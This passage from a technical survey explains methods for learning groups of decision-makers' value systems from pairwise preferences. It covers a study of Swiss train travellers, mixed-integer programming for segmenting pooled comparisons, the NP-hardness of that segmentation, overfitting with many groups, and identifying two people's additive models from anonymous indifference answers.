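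This protects the estimates against choices that a small misjudgment could have reversed, but can also distort the estimates. The commuters' true weight of 1/3 is above 2/7, so their choice of Y would count against the true weight. The right amount of protection depends on how inaccurate consumers' judgments are. In the framework of Amirnequiee and colleagues, the decision-maker sets the level of robustness and can also favour simpler solutions.

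To handle label noise, the framework weights past choices by how relevant they are for predicting future ones. Without this weighting, an analyst could mistake one person's inconsistent answers for evidence of another group.

Amirnequiee and colleagues report that, in extensive experiments, the framework predicted choices more accurately and its predictions varied less. Accurate predictions help a company decide what to sell, and Amirnequiee's *Strategic Supplier Dynamics and Decision-making in Supply Chain Management* presents the framework as a way to choose a more profitable range of products. Accurate prediction is weaker evidence that the groups are correct. For instance, populations A and B give identical predictions of a buyer's second answer from the first, although their groups differ in size and behaviour.

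## Learning the different value systems of train travellers

A conjoint survey describes products by criteria that the analyst can measure, such as price, but some things people care about, such as comfort on a train, have no ready-made scale. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) learn such scales from comparisons while also sorting people into groups and estimating how much weight each group puts on each scale. They tested the method on linked answers from a survey of Swiss train travellers.

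### One set of scores, several sets of weights

In the paper, a "value" is a goal such as saving time or travelling in comfort. A grounding is a set of functions A₁, …, Aₘ that score every option on each of m values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use one grounding for the whole population because they assume that people largely agree on what makes a journey comfortable, even if they disagree about how much comfort matters. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in multicultural societies.

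A group's value system is a weighted sum of these scores,

u(x) = w₁A₁(x) + … + wₘAₘ(x),

with positive weights that add up to 1. This is an additive value function, except that the score on one value may combine several measured features. Comfort, for example, may depend on both the number of interchanges and the headway, which is the time between trains.

Learning both parts takes two kinds of comparison. In a value comparison, a person judges which of two options is better on one value, such as which journey is more comfortable. In an overall comparison, the person chooses the option they prefer. The paper evaluates a solution by three measures:

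- Coherence is the agreement between the grounding and the value comparisons. For each value, take the share of each person's comparisons that the score gets wrong, average these shares over people and subtract the result from 1. Then average over the values.
- Representativeness is the same calculation for overall comparisons, using the value system of each person's group.
- Conciseness is the difference between the two most similar groups. For each two groups, take the share of each person's pairs that the groups' value systems rank differently, and average over people. The smallest of these averages is the conciseness.

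Suppose Anna and Ben each compare four pairs of trains, and the model puts them in separate groups. The time score contradicts one of Anna's four judgments about which train saves time and none of Ben's, so its coherence is 1 − (¼ + 0)/2 = 0.875. Anna's value system predicts all four of her overall choices and Ben's predicts three of his, so representativeness is also 0.875. The two value systems make different predictions for two of Anna's pairs and one of Ben's, so conciseness is (½ + ¼)/2 = 0.375.

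Adding groups tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt the Dunn index from cluster analysis, dividing conciseness by 1 minus representativeness. For Anna and Ben, the index is 0.375/0.125 = 3. They seek the groups and weights with the highest index, using only groundings with the highest possible coherence.

Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards would be simpler than learning them together, but it can fail. Suppose a fast train scores 1 on time and 0 on cost, a cheap train scores 0 and 1, and a third train is in between on both. A traveller likes the fast train best and the third train least. If the third train scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 for time and 0.4 for cost reproduce this ranking, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. But if it scores 0.3 on time and 0.7 on cost, its total is always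 a weighted average of the other two, so no weights can put it last. Both groundings agree with every value comparison, so choosing between them requires the traveller's overall choices.

### How the algorithm searches

The clustering step comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), where it was developed for human feedback on language models. It assigns each person to whichever model gives their answers the highest probability, refits each model to its members' answers, and repeats. This is expectation-maximization with all-or-nothing membership, so the car buyer who was a traveller with probability 0.73 would count entirely as a traveller. In a test with 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups, every annotator was in the right group after the fourth round.

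Chakraborty and colleagues then train a single language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave out that step. They add the shared grounding and a wider search, which works as follows:

1. Create a pool of candidate solutions with random weights and random groundings. Neural networks compute the scores from the features of each option. The analyst sets the maximum number of groups.
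2. Pick a candidate from the pool, favouring those with a high Dunn index. Sometimes change it at random by adding or removing a group and slightly altering the networks and weights.
3. Assign each person to the group whose value system best fits their overall choices. A candidate that has just changed skips this step once, so its new groups can adapt before people move again.
4. Adjust the weights and the grounding together, in small steps that reduce errors on both kinds of comparison and push the two most similar value systems apart. If coherence falls below the best level so far, increase the penalty for errors on value comparisons.
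5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times and put the result in the pool, where it replaces any candidate that it beats on some measures and matches on the rest. If the pool is too full, drop the worst candidate. Then return to step 2.

The random changes in step 2 have the same purpose as restarting EM from many starting points.

### Three groups of Swiss travellers

In the survey, 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The documentation page *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData* classes the choices as stated preferences, meaning that people answered survey questions rather than bought tickets. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, headway and number of interchanges. According to a data dictionary from Apollo, a software package for choice modelling, the average journey took about 53 minutes, cost about 20 Swiss francs and had one interchange.

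Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues constructed the value comparisons from the timetable data instead of collecting them from travellers. They counted the shorter journey as better on time, the cheaper one as better on cost, and a journey as more comfortable if it had both a shorter headway and fewer interchanges. In the 28% of pairs where neither journey had both, the model was free to rank comfort either way. The learned grounding reached a coherence of 1, but this shows only that the networks reproduced these definitions, not that travellers agree about comfort.

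With one group, the model put 99% of the weight on comfort and matched 80.7% of choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited the pairs where comfort had no fixed ranking. With three groups, the model matched 84.5% of choices. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched | Business trips | Shopping trips |
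|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

Business travellers were concentrated in the time group. The algorithm had no information about trip purposes, so this is some independent evidence that the group is real. The time group also had the highest average household income and the cost group the lowest, as one might expect.

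However, the groups don't correspond closely to trip purposes. The published percentages imply that the time group contained about 20 of the 37 business travellers, and that about half its members were travelling for leisure. Only about six of the 32 shoppers were in the cost group, while about 24 were in the comfort group. With numbers this small, the excess of shoppers in the cost group could easily be due to chance. The pattern was consistent across the ten runs, but they all used the same travellers.

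The improvement from 80.7% to 84.5% is also modest, at about a third of a choice per person. The paper describes no held-out choices, so these figures measure fit to the data rather than predictive accuracy. Some improvement would occur even without real groups, because the method assigns each person whichever of the three value systems best fits their nine answers. If everyone had the same value system and departed from it at random in 19.3% of choices, adding two more systems that each disagreed with it on 43% of pairs would raise the match by about 1.5 percentage points.

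The number of groups is uncertain too. The algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed, for limits from 2 to 12. The Dunn index was highest with two groups, which matched 81.5% of choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three because two groups were only slightly better than one.

They also fitted one flexible function to everyone's choices, with no values and no groups, and it matched 96.4% of them. They conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values, and that their method gives up some accuracy to gain an explanation. The function may instead have memorized the answers. Networks of the size they describe have more than 2,500 adjustable parameters, and there were only 3,492 choices. Each traveller also saw different pairs of journeys, so even people with opposite preferences would rarely have given contradictory answers about the same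 pair.

A similar method, *LoRe* (2025), which learns shared scores and personal weights from feedback on language models, has memorized its training comparisons. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that it matched 99.5% of those comparisons but only 61% of new ones.

### What the weights mean

Like the car buyers' w, a weight has meaning only relative to the units of its score, so a weight of 0.7 on time doesn't mean that the time group cares 70% about time. Suppose a group has weights of 0.7 on time and 0.3 on cost. If we double every time score and halve the weight on time, each weighted score stays the same. The weights are now 0.35 and 0.3, and dividing both by 0.65 to make them add up to 1 gives 0.54 and 0.46. This division multiplies every total by the same factor, so the group still ranks all journeys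 as before. The order of journeys by time score also stays the same. Coherence, representativeness and conciseness depend only on rankings, so they don't change.

Differences between groups are more informative. If a second group has weights of 0.3 on time and 0.7 on cost, the same doubling changes them to 0.18 and 0.82. The ratio of the time weight to the cost weight halves in both groups, so the first group's ratio is still 5.4 times the second's. If the shapes of the scores are known, we can tell from the choices that one group cares more about time relative to cost than another, even though the weights themselves are arbitrary.

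Without value comparisons, we would lose this information as well. Call the time and cost scores T and C. We could replace them with 0.7T + 0.3C and 0.3T + 0.7C, then put all the first group's weight on the first new score and all the second group's weight on the second. Everyone's totals would stay the same, but two groups with mixed priorities would look as if they each cared about a single value.

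Eldagla and colleagues prove a more general version of this for weights that may be negative or add up to any number. The weights can undo any invertible mixing of the shared scores, so the data identify each person's overall function but not the separate scores. *LoRe* and the method in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learn from overall choices alone, so people don't need to be able to explain their criteria, but the learned scores have no fixed meaning. Value comparisons prevent such mixing. Used as the time score, 0.7T + 0.3C would sometimes rank a slow, cheap train above a slightly faster, expensive one, which contradicts the comparisons on time.

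Value comparisons determine the order of the options on each value but not the distances between them, as the example with the third train showed, so the overall choices have to determine the distances. If each value depends on separate criteria, the uniqueness theorem for additive value functions applies. Under its conditions, unlimited overall comparisons identify each weighted score wᵢAᵢ, apart from a constant and a common unit. Nine choices per person, with comfort only partly defined, determine these scores much less precisely.

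Two further experiments on the train data show how much this freedom matters. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fixed the grounding before fitting the weights, a single group matched 75.0% of choices, compared with 80.7% when they learned both together. Coherence was perfect in both cases, so the value comparisons gave no reason to prefer either grounding. In the other, they relaxed the meaning of the scores by no longer increasing the penalty for value-comparison errors. Three groups then matched 86.4% of choices, but the time group disappeared, and no group put more than 12% of its weight on time.

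The Bradley–Terry model could in principle set the unit of each score, given real value comparisons with some disagreement. Under this model, if 73% of answers rate one journey above another on time, their time scores differ by 1. Adding the same constant to every journey's score on a value would still leave the model's predictions unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes this for Bradley–Terry models in general, and adds that only options linked by comparisons share a scale. In the train data, however, the constructed value comparisons contain no disagreement, so no finite unit fits best, just as for a consumer whose choices a value function fits perfectly.

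Normalizing the weights could also determine the units, but only under a questionable assumption. In the example with two groups, doubling the time scores and renormalizing multiplies the first group's totals by 1.54 and the second group's by 1.18. Under Bradley–Terry, larger totals mean more consistent choices, so this change would be detectable with unlimited data. If there are at least as many groups as values, and the groups' weights differ enough, only one set of units would fit. But this works only because requiring the weights to add up to 1 restricts how consistent each group can be. If one group answers more carelessly than another, the estimated units will be wrong. The latent class models used in marketing let consistency vary freely between groups, which leaves the units undetermined again.

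A simpler solution is to scale every score as UTA does, from 0 for the worst journey in the data to 1 for the best. A weight would then show how important it is to move from worst to best on that value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' networks have no such fixed range, so their weights are harder to interpret.

### From single choices to sequences of decisions

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions. The options are whole courses of action, such as everything a firefighter does in a burning building. The grounding gives each step a reward on each value, and a course of action's score is the sum of its rewards. Each group has its own weights and policy, which is a rule for choosing actions to maximise the weighted reward.

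The new algorithm, SVSL-P, starts from a fixed set of comparisons, then runs its policies and collects people's comparisons of the results, overall and on each value. It also merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. Instead of using the Dunn index, it minimizes (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness), which gives representativeness more influence.

The tests used simulated people, so the true rewards and weights were known. In the firefighter environment, 15 people with five different value systems weighed professionalism against saving lives at all costs. In the car environment, 28 people with 14 value systems weighed reaching a destination against pedestrian safety and comfort. The researchers held out half of each person's initial comparisons for testing.

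The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL is a version of the 2025 algorithm that involves no further questions. PbMORL, an existing method, learns rewards and policies but not groups, so they assigned people to the best of a set of evenly spaced weights. The table shows representativeness on held-out comparisons and the maximum utility loss, the largest amount of weighted reward a person could lose by relying on the groups' policies instead of the best known ones.

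| Method | Firefighters: representativeness | Firefighters: maximum loss | Car: representativeness | Car: maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL | 0.915 | 46.7 | 0.771 | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 1.24 | 0.890 | 1.78 |
| SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.17 | 0.908 | 1.52 |

SVSL correctly predicted 91.5% of the held-out comparisons in the firefighter environment, but its policies were useless. Its learned rewards worked for courses of action like those in the data, but not for those that resulted from training a policy to maximize the rewards. SVSL-P corrected this by collecting comparisons of the policies' own behaviour. However, the comparison between the two algorithms isn't entirely fair, because SVSL-P received much more data.

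SVSL-P usually found four groups in the firefighter environment, which had five value systems, and four to six in the car environment, which had 14. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that some different weights lead to nearly the same preferences over the available courses of action. If so, the weights can't be distinguished by comparing those courses, and a small number of groups can predict well without matching the true value systems. The opposite problem also occurred, when two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy.

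The main obstacle to using SVSL-P with real people is the amount of feedback it needs. In the firefighter environment, the published settings have 11 people judge 300 pairs in each of 400 rounds. That is 1.3 million judgments in total, or about 88,000 per simulated person, whereas the Swiss travellers answered nine questions each. Each judgment also includes a separate answer for every value.

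## Sorting pooled comparisons into groups by mixed-integer programming

In *Learning multiple multicriteria additive models from heterogeneous preferences*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2024) study how to split pooled comparisons into groups and fit a UTA model to each group, a task they call Preference Learning and Segmentation. For example, a supermarket that has only anonymous sales data could use this to choose a product list that suits several kinds of customer.

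The methods above keep all of a person's answers in the same group, but here the analyst has to place each comparison separately. Auriau and colleagues use mixed-integer programming to search for the best solution and propose a heuristic for larger data sets. The program, hardness argument and heuristic below are reconstructions, so they may differ from those in the paper.

### The program

Suppose there are N comparisons, and comparison j says that someone preferred option aⱼ to option bⱼ. The analyst chooses the number of groups K and the breakpoints of the marginal value functions. The program then has three sets of unknowns:

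- the value functions v₁, …, v_K, one for each group, described by their values at the breakpoints;
- a variable zⱼₖ for each comparison and group, which is 1 if comparison j belongs to group k and 0 if it doesn't;
- an error σⱼ ≥ 0 for each comparison.

The program minimises the total error Σⱼ σⱼ, subject to

vₖ(aⱼ) − vₖ(bⱼ) + σⱼ ≥ ε − (1 + ε)(1 − zⱼₖ) for every comparison j and group k,

Σₖ zⱼₖ = 1 for every comparison j.

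Each value function must also satisfy the monotonicity and normalization constraints of UTA.

The variable zⱼₖ determines whether the first inequality applies. If comparison j belongs to group k, the last term is zero, and the inequality requires group k's function to score aⱼ at least ε higher than bⱼ, with the error making up any shortfall. If the comparison belongs to another group, the right side is −1. Normalized scores lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is never below −1 and the inequality has no effect. The second line assigns each comparison to exactly one group.

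With one group (K = 1), the program is ordinary UTA with one error per comparison. With two groups and 1,024 comparisons, it has 2,048 binary variables. If there are six criteria with five pieces each, the two value functions add only 60 continuous unknowns, so most of the difficulty comes from assigning comparisons to groups.

If the smallest total error is zero, the comparisons can be split into K groups that each follow a UTA model. Auriau and colleagues (2026) describe a two-player game that uses this test to enforce its rules. One player asks questions to try to work out two hidden value functions. The other may secretly change the functions during the game, as long as some pair of UTA models still fits all the answers so far. The first player wins only by asking questions that leave a single possible pair.

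### Five answers from car buyers

Suppose a dealer uses the model with a single weight w on range to sort five anonymous answers to offers of extra range at a higher price.

| Extra range | Extra price | Answer | Implied weight on range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | €15,000 | Accepted | w > 3/7 |
| 100 km | €15,000 | Accepted | w > 0.6 |
| 200 km | €15,000 | Declined | w < 3/7 |
| 300 km | €20,000 | Declined | w < 0.4 |
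| 180 km | €2,000 | Accepted | w > 0.1 |

Each of the first two answers contradicts each of the next two, so with two groups, the first two must go in one group and the next two in the other. One group has a weight above 0.6 and the other a weight below 0.4.

The fifth answer fits either group, because the total error is zero wherever we put it. Any solution of the program will place it in one of them, but the choice is arbitrary.

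The fifth answer also adds no information about the weights. If we knew it came from the group with the lower weight, that weight would have to be between 0.1 and 0.4. But it could have come from the other group, whose weight is above 0.1 anyway, so the lower weight could still be anything below 0.4. If answers were linked by person, we might have been able to identify the group from the same person's refusal of another offer.

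Undetermined answers also make the group sizes uncertain. In this example, the group with the higher weight gave either two or three of the five answers. In a larger sample, the dealer could estimate each group's share from offers that only one group would accept, provided that buyers received the offers at random. Counting the comparisons the program placed in each group would be unreliable, because many placements could be arbitrary.

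### Why the search is hard

Auriau and colleagues show that Preference Learning and Segmentation is computationally difficult. We can see why by turning a graph-colouring problem into a set of comparisons. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. The problem is to colour the points with K colours so that joined points have different colours.

Each point i in the graph gets one criterion and one comparison. In comparison i, the preferred option has the best level on criterion i and the worst level on every other criterion. The rejected option has the best level on the criteria of the points joined to i and the worst level on the rest. A value function agrees with this comparison only if its weight on criterion i is greater than its total weight on the criteria of those points.

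If points i and j are joined, comparison i requires more weight on criterion i than on criterion j, and comparison j requires the opposite, so the two comparisons can't belong to the same group. If no two points in a set are joined, one value function can satisfy all their comparisons by dividing nearly all its weight equally among their criteria. The comparisons can therefore be split into K groups exactly when the graph can be coloured with K colours.

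Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph, and one that did would also solve many other hard problems quickly. An algorithm that could always sort comparisons into three groups quickly could also solve the three-colour problem quickly. Checking whether two colours are enough is easy, but sorting comparisons into two groups is still hard. A longer version of the construction shows this by adding sets of three comparisons in which any two can share a group but all three cannot.

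The construction needs as many criteria as comparisons, but real problems have far fewer criteria. With linear marginal value functions and six criteria, for example, 128 comparisons divide the possible weights into at most about 276 million regions, and all weights within a region agree with the same comparisons. For two groups, checking every pair of regions would be enough. There are up to 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs, far fewer than the 3 × 10³⁸ ways to assign 128 comparisons to two groups, but still too many to check one by one.

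Software for mixed-integer programming usually uses branch and bound to avoid checking every possibility. It first solves an easier problem in which each zⱼₖ can be a fraction. The smallest error in this easier problem can't be larger than in the original, so it is a lower bound. The software then solves the easier problem with one of these variables fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and continues the same way with the other variables. It can discard a branch when the branch's lower bound is higher than the error of a solution it has already found.

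This program gives weak lower bounds. With two groups, the easier problem can assign half of every comparison to each group. If ε is 0.05, the main inequality then requires only that

vₖ(aⱼ) − vₖ(bⱼ) + σⱼ ≥ −0.475.

A value function that weights six criteria equally will rarely score the chosen option that far below the rejected one. The easier problem can therefore have zero error even if people chose at random, and the software may have to fix many assignments before it can discard anything. With three groups, the threshold is even lower, at −0.65.

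Because the groups are numbered arbitrarily, each solution also has equivalent versions that differ only in numbering, six in total when there are three groups. Assigning one comparison to group 1 in advance removes some of these duplicates without excluding any distinct solution.

### A heuristic for larger data sets

A heuristic looks for a good solution without guaranteeing that it is the best one. The simplest heuristic for this problem alternates between the two parts that are easy separately:

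1. Choose K value functions at random.
2. Assign each comparison to the function that agrees with it best, meaning the one that needs the smallest error.
3. Run UTA on each group's comparisons to find a new value function for the group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no comparison changes group.

This is like the clustering step in *MaxMin-RLHF*, except that it reassigns single comparisons rather than people. Each round requires solving only K linear programs, which is fast even with thousands of comparisons. Neither step can increase the total error, and there are finitely many ways to assign the comparisons, so the process stops as long as ties don't make comparisons move back and forth.

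It can stop at a poor solution, however. Suppose four points in the colouring problem form a row, with lines from A to B, B to C and C to D. The corresponding comparisons require the following:

- comparison A: more weight on criterion A than on B;
- comparison B: more weight on B than on A and C together;
- comparison C: more weight on C than on B and D together;
- comparison D: more weight on D than on C.

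Comparisons A and C fit one value function, and B and D fit another, so grouping them this way gives zero error. But suppose the heuristic has put A and D in one group and B and C in the other. The first group's function puts half its weight on each of criteria A and D, which satisfies both comparisons in the group. The second group's function puts half its weight on each of criteria B and C. It scores the options in comparisons B and C as ties, so each comparison needs an error of ε. Moving either one to the first group would require a larger error, because the first group's function scores the chosen option 0 and the rejected one 0.5. The heuristic therefore stops without moving any comparison.

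Running the heuristic from many random starting points makes this less likely, as with EM. The analyst can also start the mixed-integer program from the heuristic's solution. The solver may then find a better solution or prove that none exists.

### When any set of answers fits

A perfect fit can be meaningless if there are too many groups. With n criteria, n groups can perfectly fit any finite set of strict comparisons in which each preferred option is better than the rejected one on at least one criterion. This limit is derived here.

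To see why, assign each comparison to the group for one criterion on which the chosen option is better. Give each group a value function with nearly all its weight on its own criterion. The chosen option in each comparison then gets the higher value, because the other criteria together have too little weight to cancel its advantage on the group's criterion.

The weight a group's main criterion needs depends on the smallest difference on that criterion among the group's comparisons. Suppose the marginal value functions are linear and this difference is a tenth of the scale. With a weight of 0.92, the chosen option gains at least 0.092 on the main criterion and loses at most 0.08 on all the others combined. If the program also requires a margin ε of 0.05, a weight of 0.96 is enough, since the gain is then at least 0.096 and the loss at most 0.04. With linear functions, a perfect fit of this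 kind is possible only if ε is smaller than the smallest difference.

The car buyers' offers involve two criteria, range and price. A group with w = 0.99 could account for every acceptance in the table, and a group with w = 0.01 for every refusal, so two groups would have fit the five answers even if the buyers had chosen at random. The same two groups would fit any number of answers to such offers, unless an offer is so one-sided that both groups would accept it or both would refuse it. More extreme weights would fit the answers to those offers too.

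With fewer groups than criteria, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but the fit can still look good. Suppose the ratings of the options are random and independent, and people choose by tossing a coin. A value function that depends on only one criterion matches half the answers on average, and a second function, based on another criterion, matches half of the rest. With K such functions, the expected share of answers matched by at least one is 1 − 1/2ᴷ.

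| Number of groups | Share of coin-toss answers that fit at least one group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% |

No other increasing functions chosen in advance would do better on average. Functions fitted to the answers can do better, especially in small samples. Three UTA models with six criteria and five pieces per criterion have 87 free values after normalization. With 128 comparisons, there are fewer than 1.5 answers per free value, so even a fit well above 87.5% would be weak evidence.

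### Groups that are too extreme

More answers reduce this kind of overfitting, but two functions can still account for every error-free answer if all the groups' true value functions are weighted averages of those two. If a group's true function v is a weighted average of v′ and v″, and v scores a above b, then at least one of v′ and v″ must also score a above b, because otherwise their average couldn't.

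The commuters have w = 1/3 and the travellers have w = 2/3. Both functions are weighted averages of those with w = 0 and w = 1, so even unlimited error-free comparisons would be consistent with one group that cares only about price and another that cares only about range. The comparisons would show that one weight is at most 1/3 and the other at least 2/3, but they wouldn't rule out more extreme weights.

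This can happen even when there are fewer groups than criteria. Suppose the weights on range, price and luggage space are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one group and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other. Two groups with weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 in one and 0, 0.3 and 0.7 in the other would also fit all their answers. A seller who relied on this solution would think that one group had no interest in luggage space and the other had none in range, although both groups value both.

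The margin ε can make the program favour such solutions. A traveller who would pay €19,000 for an extra 100 km gains only 2/3 − 1.9/3 ≈ 0.03 in the units of the car example. If ε is 0.05, the true function needs an error of about 0.02 to fit this answer. A function with w = 0.9 gives a gain of 0.71 and needs no error. The program would therefore choose the wrong weight unless other answers prevented it.

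The missing information is in how often people give each answer. Suppose the dealer offers 100 km for €30,000, which only buyers with w above 0.75 would accept. If half the buyers cared only about range, half would accept, but everyone declines. The program doesn't penalize the more extreme weight for this, because it can assign all the refusals to the other group. A method that also estimates the groups' shares and predicts how many buyers will accept could reject this solution.

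Asking different questions would also help. If the dealer asks what price increase would exactly offset 100 km of extra range, a traveller would say €20,000 and someone with w = 0.9 would say €90,000. If one person from each group answers the same comparison and both decline, both weights must be below the threshold. The analyst doesn't need to know who gave which answer. Auriau and colleagues' 2026 identifiability theorem uses indifference questions that both people answer.

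In slides from June 2026, Auriau and colleagues describe an experiment to measure how much such differences in the data matter. They generate two random UTA models with four criteria and five pieces per criterion, and draw error-free answers from them. Another mixed-integer program calculates the diameter of the set of compatible solutions, which is the largest distance between any two of them. A small diameter means that every compatible solution is close to the true one. They repeat this 20 times for each kind of data, varying whether answers are comparisons or indifferences, whether both people or only one answers each question, and whether the analyst can choose questions based on earlier answers.

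The 2024 problem has the least informative combination, a fixed set of comparisons with one person's answer to each. By the argument about averages, the diameter can't shrink to zero, however many comparisons there are, unless the true functions are already as extreme as the model allows. If two randomly drawn, strictly increasing functions differ, they can always be moved slightly further apart without breaking any of UTA's constraints.

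### The synthetic and car experiments

The published code for the 2024 paper runs both the mixed-integer program and the heuristic on synthetic data and on a survey of car preferences. The synthetic experiments have six criteria and one, two or three groups. The learning sets contain 128 or 1,024 comparisons, with an error rate of 0% or 5%. The commands use four random seeds for each of these 12 combinations, so each method is fitted to 48 synthetic data sets.

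The car experiments, like the Swiss train survey, use stated preferences. The methods fit two to five groups to learning sets of 128 or 512 comparisons. Two different random splits separate the learning data from the test data. The true groups, if there are any, are unknown.

The synthetic experiments always have fewer groups than criteria, so the guarantee of a perfect fit doesn't apply to them. It would apply to the largest models fitted to the car survey, which have five groups, if the cars were described by five criteria or fewer. Even with more criteria, five groups could match about 97% of random answers if the ratings were independent. Judging the survey's fit therefore requires comparing it with the fit to random answers about the same cars. An analyst could reverse each answer with probability one half, fit the models again and see how much the error increased.

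When the data are synthetic, researchers know the true groups and can check how many comparisons the method places correctly. But the best possible result may be well below 100%. If the ratings of the options are independent, any two UTA models agree on at least half of all pairs, because an option with generally better ratings tends to score higher in both. When the two groups agree on a pair, the answer doesn't show which group it came from. With two groups of equal size, even someone who knew both value functions exactly could therefore place at most 75% of the comparisons correctly on average. So the method could recover the value functions almost perfectly and still place a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong group.

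Questions that force a choice between criteria can separate groups more often. If the dealer's offers have prices spread evenly from zero to €25,000 per 100 km, commuters and travellers disagree on 60% of them. A dealer who knew both weights could then assign 80% of the answers to the right group.

Errors can also look like answers from another group. If a traveller declines an extra 200 km for €15,000 by mistake, a commuter would give the same answer, so the program can move the comparison to the commuters' group without any error. Among 1,024 comparisons, an error rate of 5% would produce about 51 wrong answers. If these occurred at random and there were two groups, up to half of them could fit the other group's true value function and add nothing to the total error. The total error is therefore a poor measure of how reliable people's answers are.

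### What a held-out test has to measure

Held-out data are useful only if the test requires a real prediction. Counting a new pooled comparison as correct if it agrees with at least one group does not require one, because the analyst can choose the group after seeing the answer. Groups that each use a single criterion would do just as well on new answers decided by coin toss as on the old ones, and n such groups would account for nearly all the answers in which the chosen option was better on some criterion.

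A better test is to predict each answer before seeing it, using the estimated shares of the groups. If travellers are 40% of buyers and only they would accept an offer, the model should predict a 40% chance of acceptance. The dealer can check this against the acceptance rate for many such offers. This also tests for groups that are too extreme, since a model with such groups would predict acceptances that don't occur.

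Even the correct model has limited accuracy in such a test. If two equally large groups disagree on half the pairs, it can predict only 75% of individual answers, because chance determines whether the respondent is a commuter or a traveller. An accuracy of 75% could therefore be the best possible here. But if the best group is chosen for each answer afterwards, matching 75% of answers is no better than fitting coin tosses.

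A perfect fit is much more informative when each person's answers are linked. Suppose each person answers nine questions, as in the Swiss train survey, and all nine answers must fit the same group. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 1 in 512 chance of agreeing with a given value function on all nine. With six fixed value functions, the chance of fully agreeing with at least one is at most 1.2%. If the answers are pooled, the same six functions can account for more than 98% of that person's answers on average, when each function depends on a different criterion and the ratings are independent.

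## Two people who answer the same questions anonymously

Pooled data are more informative if two people both answer every question, even when nobody records who gave which answer. Auriau and colleagues study this anonymous case in their February 2026 paper. The analyst asks indifference questions, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, and both people answer truthfully and without error.

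Both people have UTA models with strictly increasing marginal value functions, and the analyst knows the breakpoints. The paper's theorem is that a finite number of questions is enough to identify both models. This is slightly too strong, because some pairs of models can't be identified by any number of questions. The method works for nearly all other pairs.

### Standard sequences with one person and with two

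With one person, the analyst can use a standard sequence, in which each question starts from the previous answer. In an example from the slides by Auriau and colleagues, the first question asks what range would make a $30,000 car as good as a $25,000 car with 250 km. The answers are 280, 310, 330 and 345 km, and each increase in range is worth $5,000 in price. The increases shrink from 30 km to 15 km, so this buyer values an extra kilometre more when the car already has a long range.

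Two more questions measure the price scale, using the increase from 250 to 280 km as the unit. The buyer would pay $5,000 more for this increase when the car costs $30,000, but only $3,500 more when it costs $35,000. The price steps from $30,000 to $35,000 and from $35,000 to $38,500 are therefore equally valuable to the buyer.

These six answers are enough to score 20 cars, one for each combination of five ranges and four prices. A car's score is its number of range steps minus its number of price steps. For example, a car with 330 km at $35,000 scores 3 − 2 = 1, so it is as good as one with 280 km at $25,000. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot compare the method to measuring a rod by laying copies of a shorter one end to end. A smaller unit gives a finer grid, and in the limit the grid determines the whole function.

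With two people, the method becomes ambiguous at the second question. Suppose the answers to the first question are 280 and 310 km. The next question should start from the previous answer, but now there are two. If the analyst starts from 280 km and gets 320 and 330 km, one of these is the next step for the person who said 280, but the analyst can't tell which. The remaining answer isn't a step in the other person's sequence, because that person's first step ended at 310 km. The third question would have to start from one of several uncertain points.

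Auriau and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the marginal value functions consist of straight pieces. Each person then has one unknown slope on each piece, which the analyst can measure from any starting point within the piece.

### Questions within one rectangle

We will call the two people Lea and Max and assume for now that the cars differ only in price and range. If we plot price against range, the breakpoints divide the plane into a grid of rectangles. Within a rectangle, each person trades price against range at a constant rate, so their indifference curves are straight lines. The curves bend only where they cross into another rectangle.

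The grid must include both people's breakpoints. *Identification de plusieurs fonctions de valeurs additives à partir de préférences exprimées*, an earlier summary in French by Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, gives a reason these might differ. One buyer has €30,000 in savings and the other has €40,000, and each must borrow to buy a car that costs more than their savings. The price scale then needs breakpoints at both amounts, although each buyer's slope may change at only one of them.

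Each person's function can have its own unit, so we can say that €1,000 is worth 1 to both Lea and Max on the first piece of the price scale. This doesn't assume that money matters equally to them. A slope of 2 per 10 km of range then means that the person would pay €2,000 for an extra 10 km.

Suppose the first price piece runs from €20,000 to €30,000 and the first range piece from 100 to 300 km. Lea's slope on this range piece is 1 and Max's is 2. The analyst starts from a €20,000 car with a range of 100 km and asks what range would make up for paying €10,000 more. Lea says 200 km and Max says 150 km. Both answers are below 300 km, so the analyst can get the slopes 1 and 2 from them.

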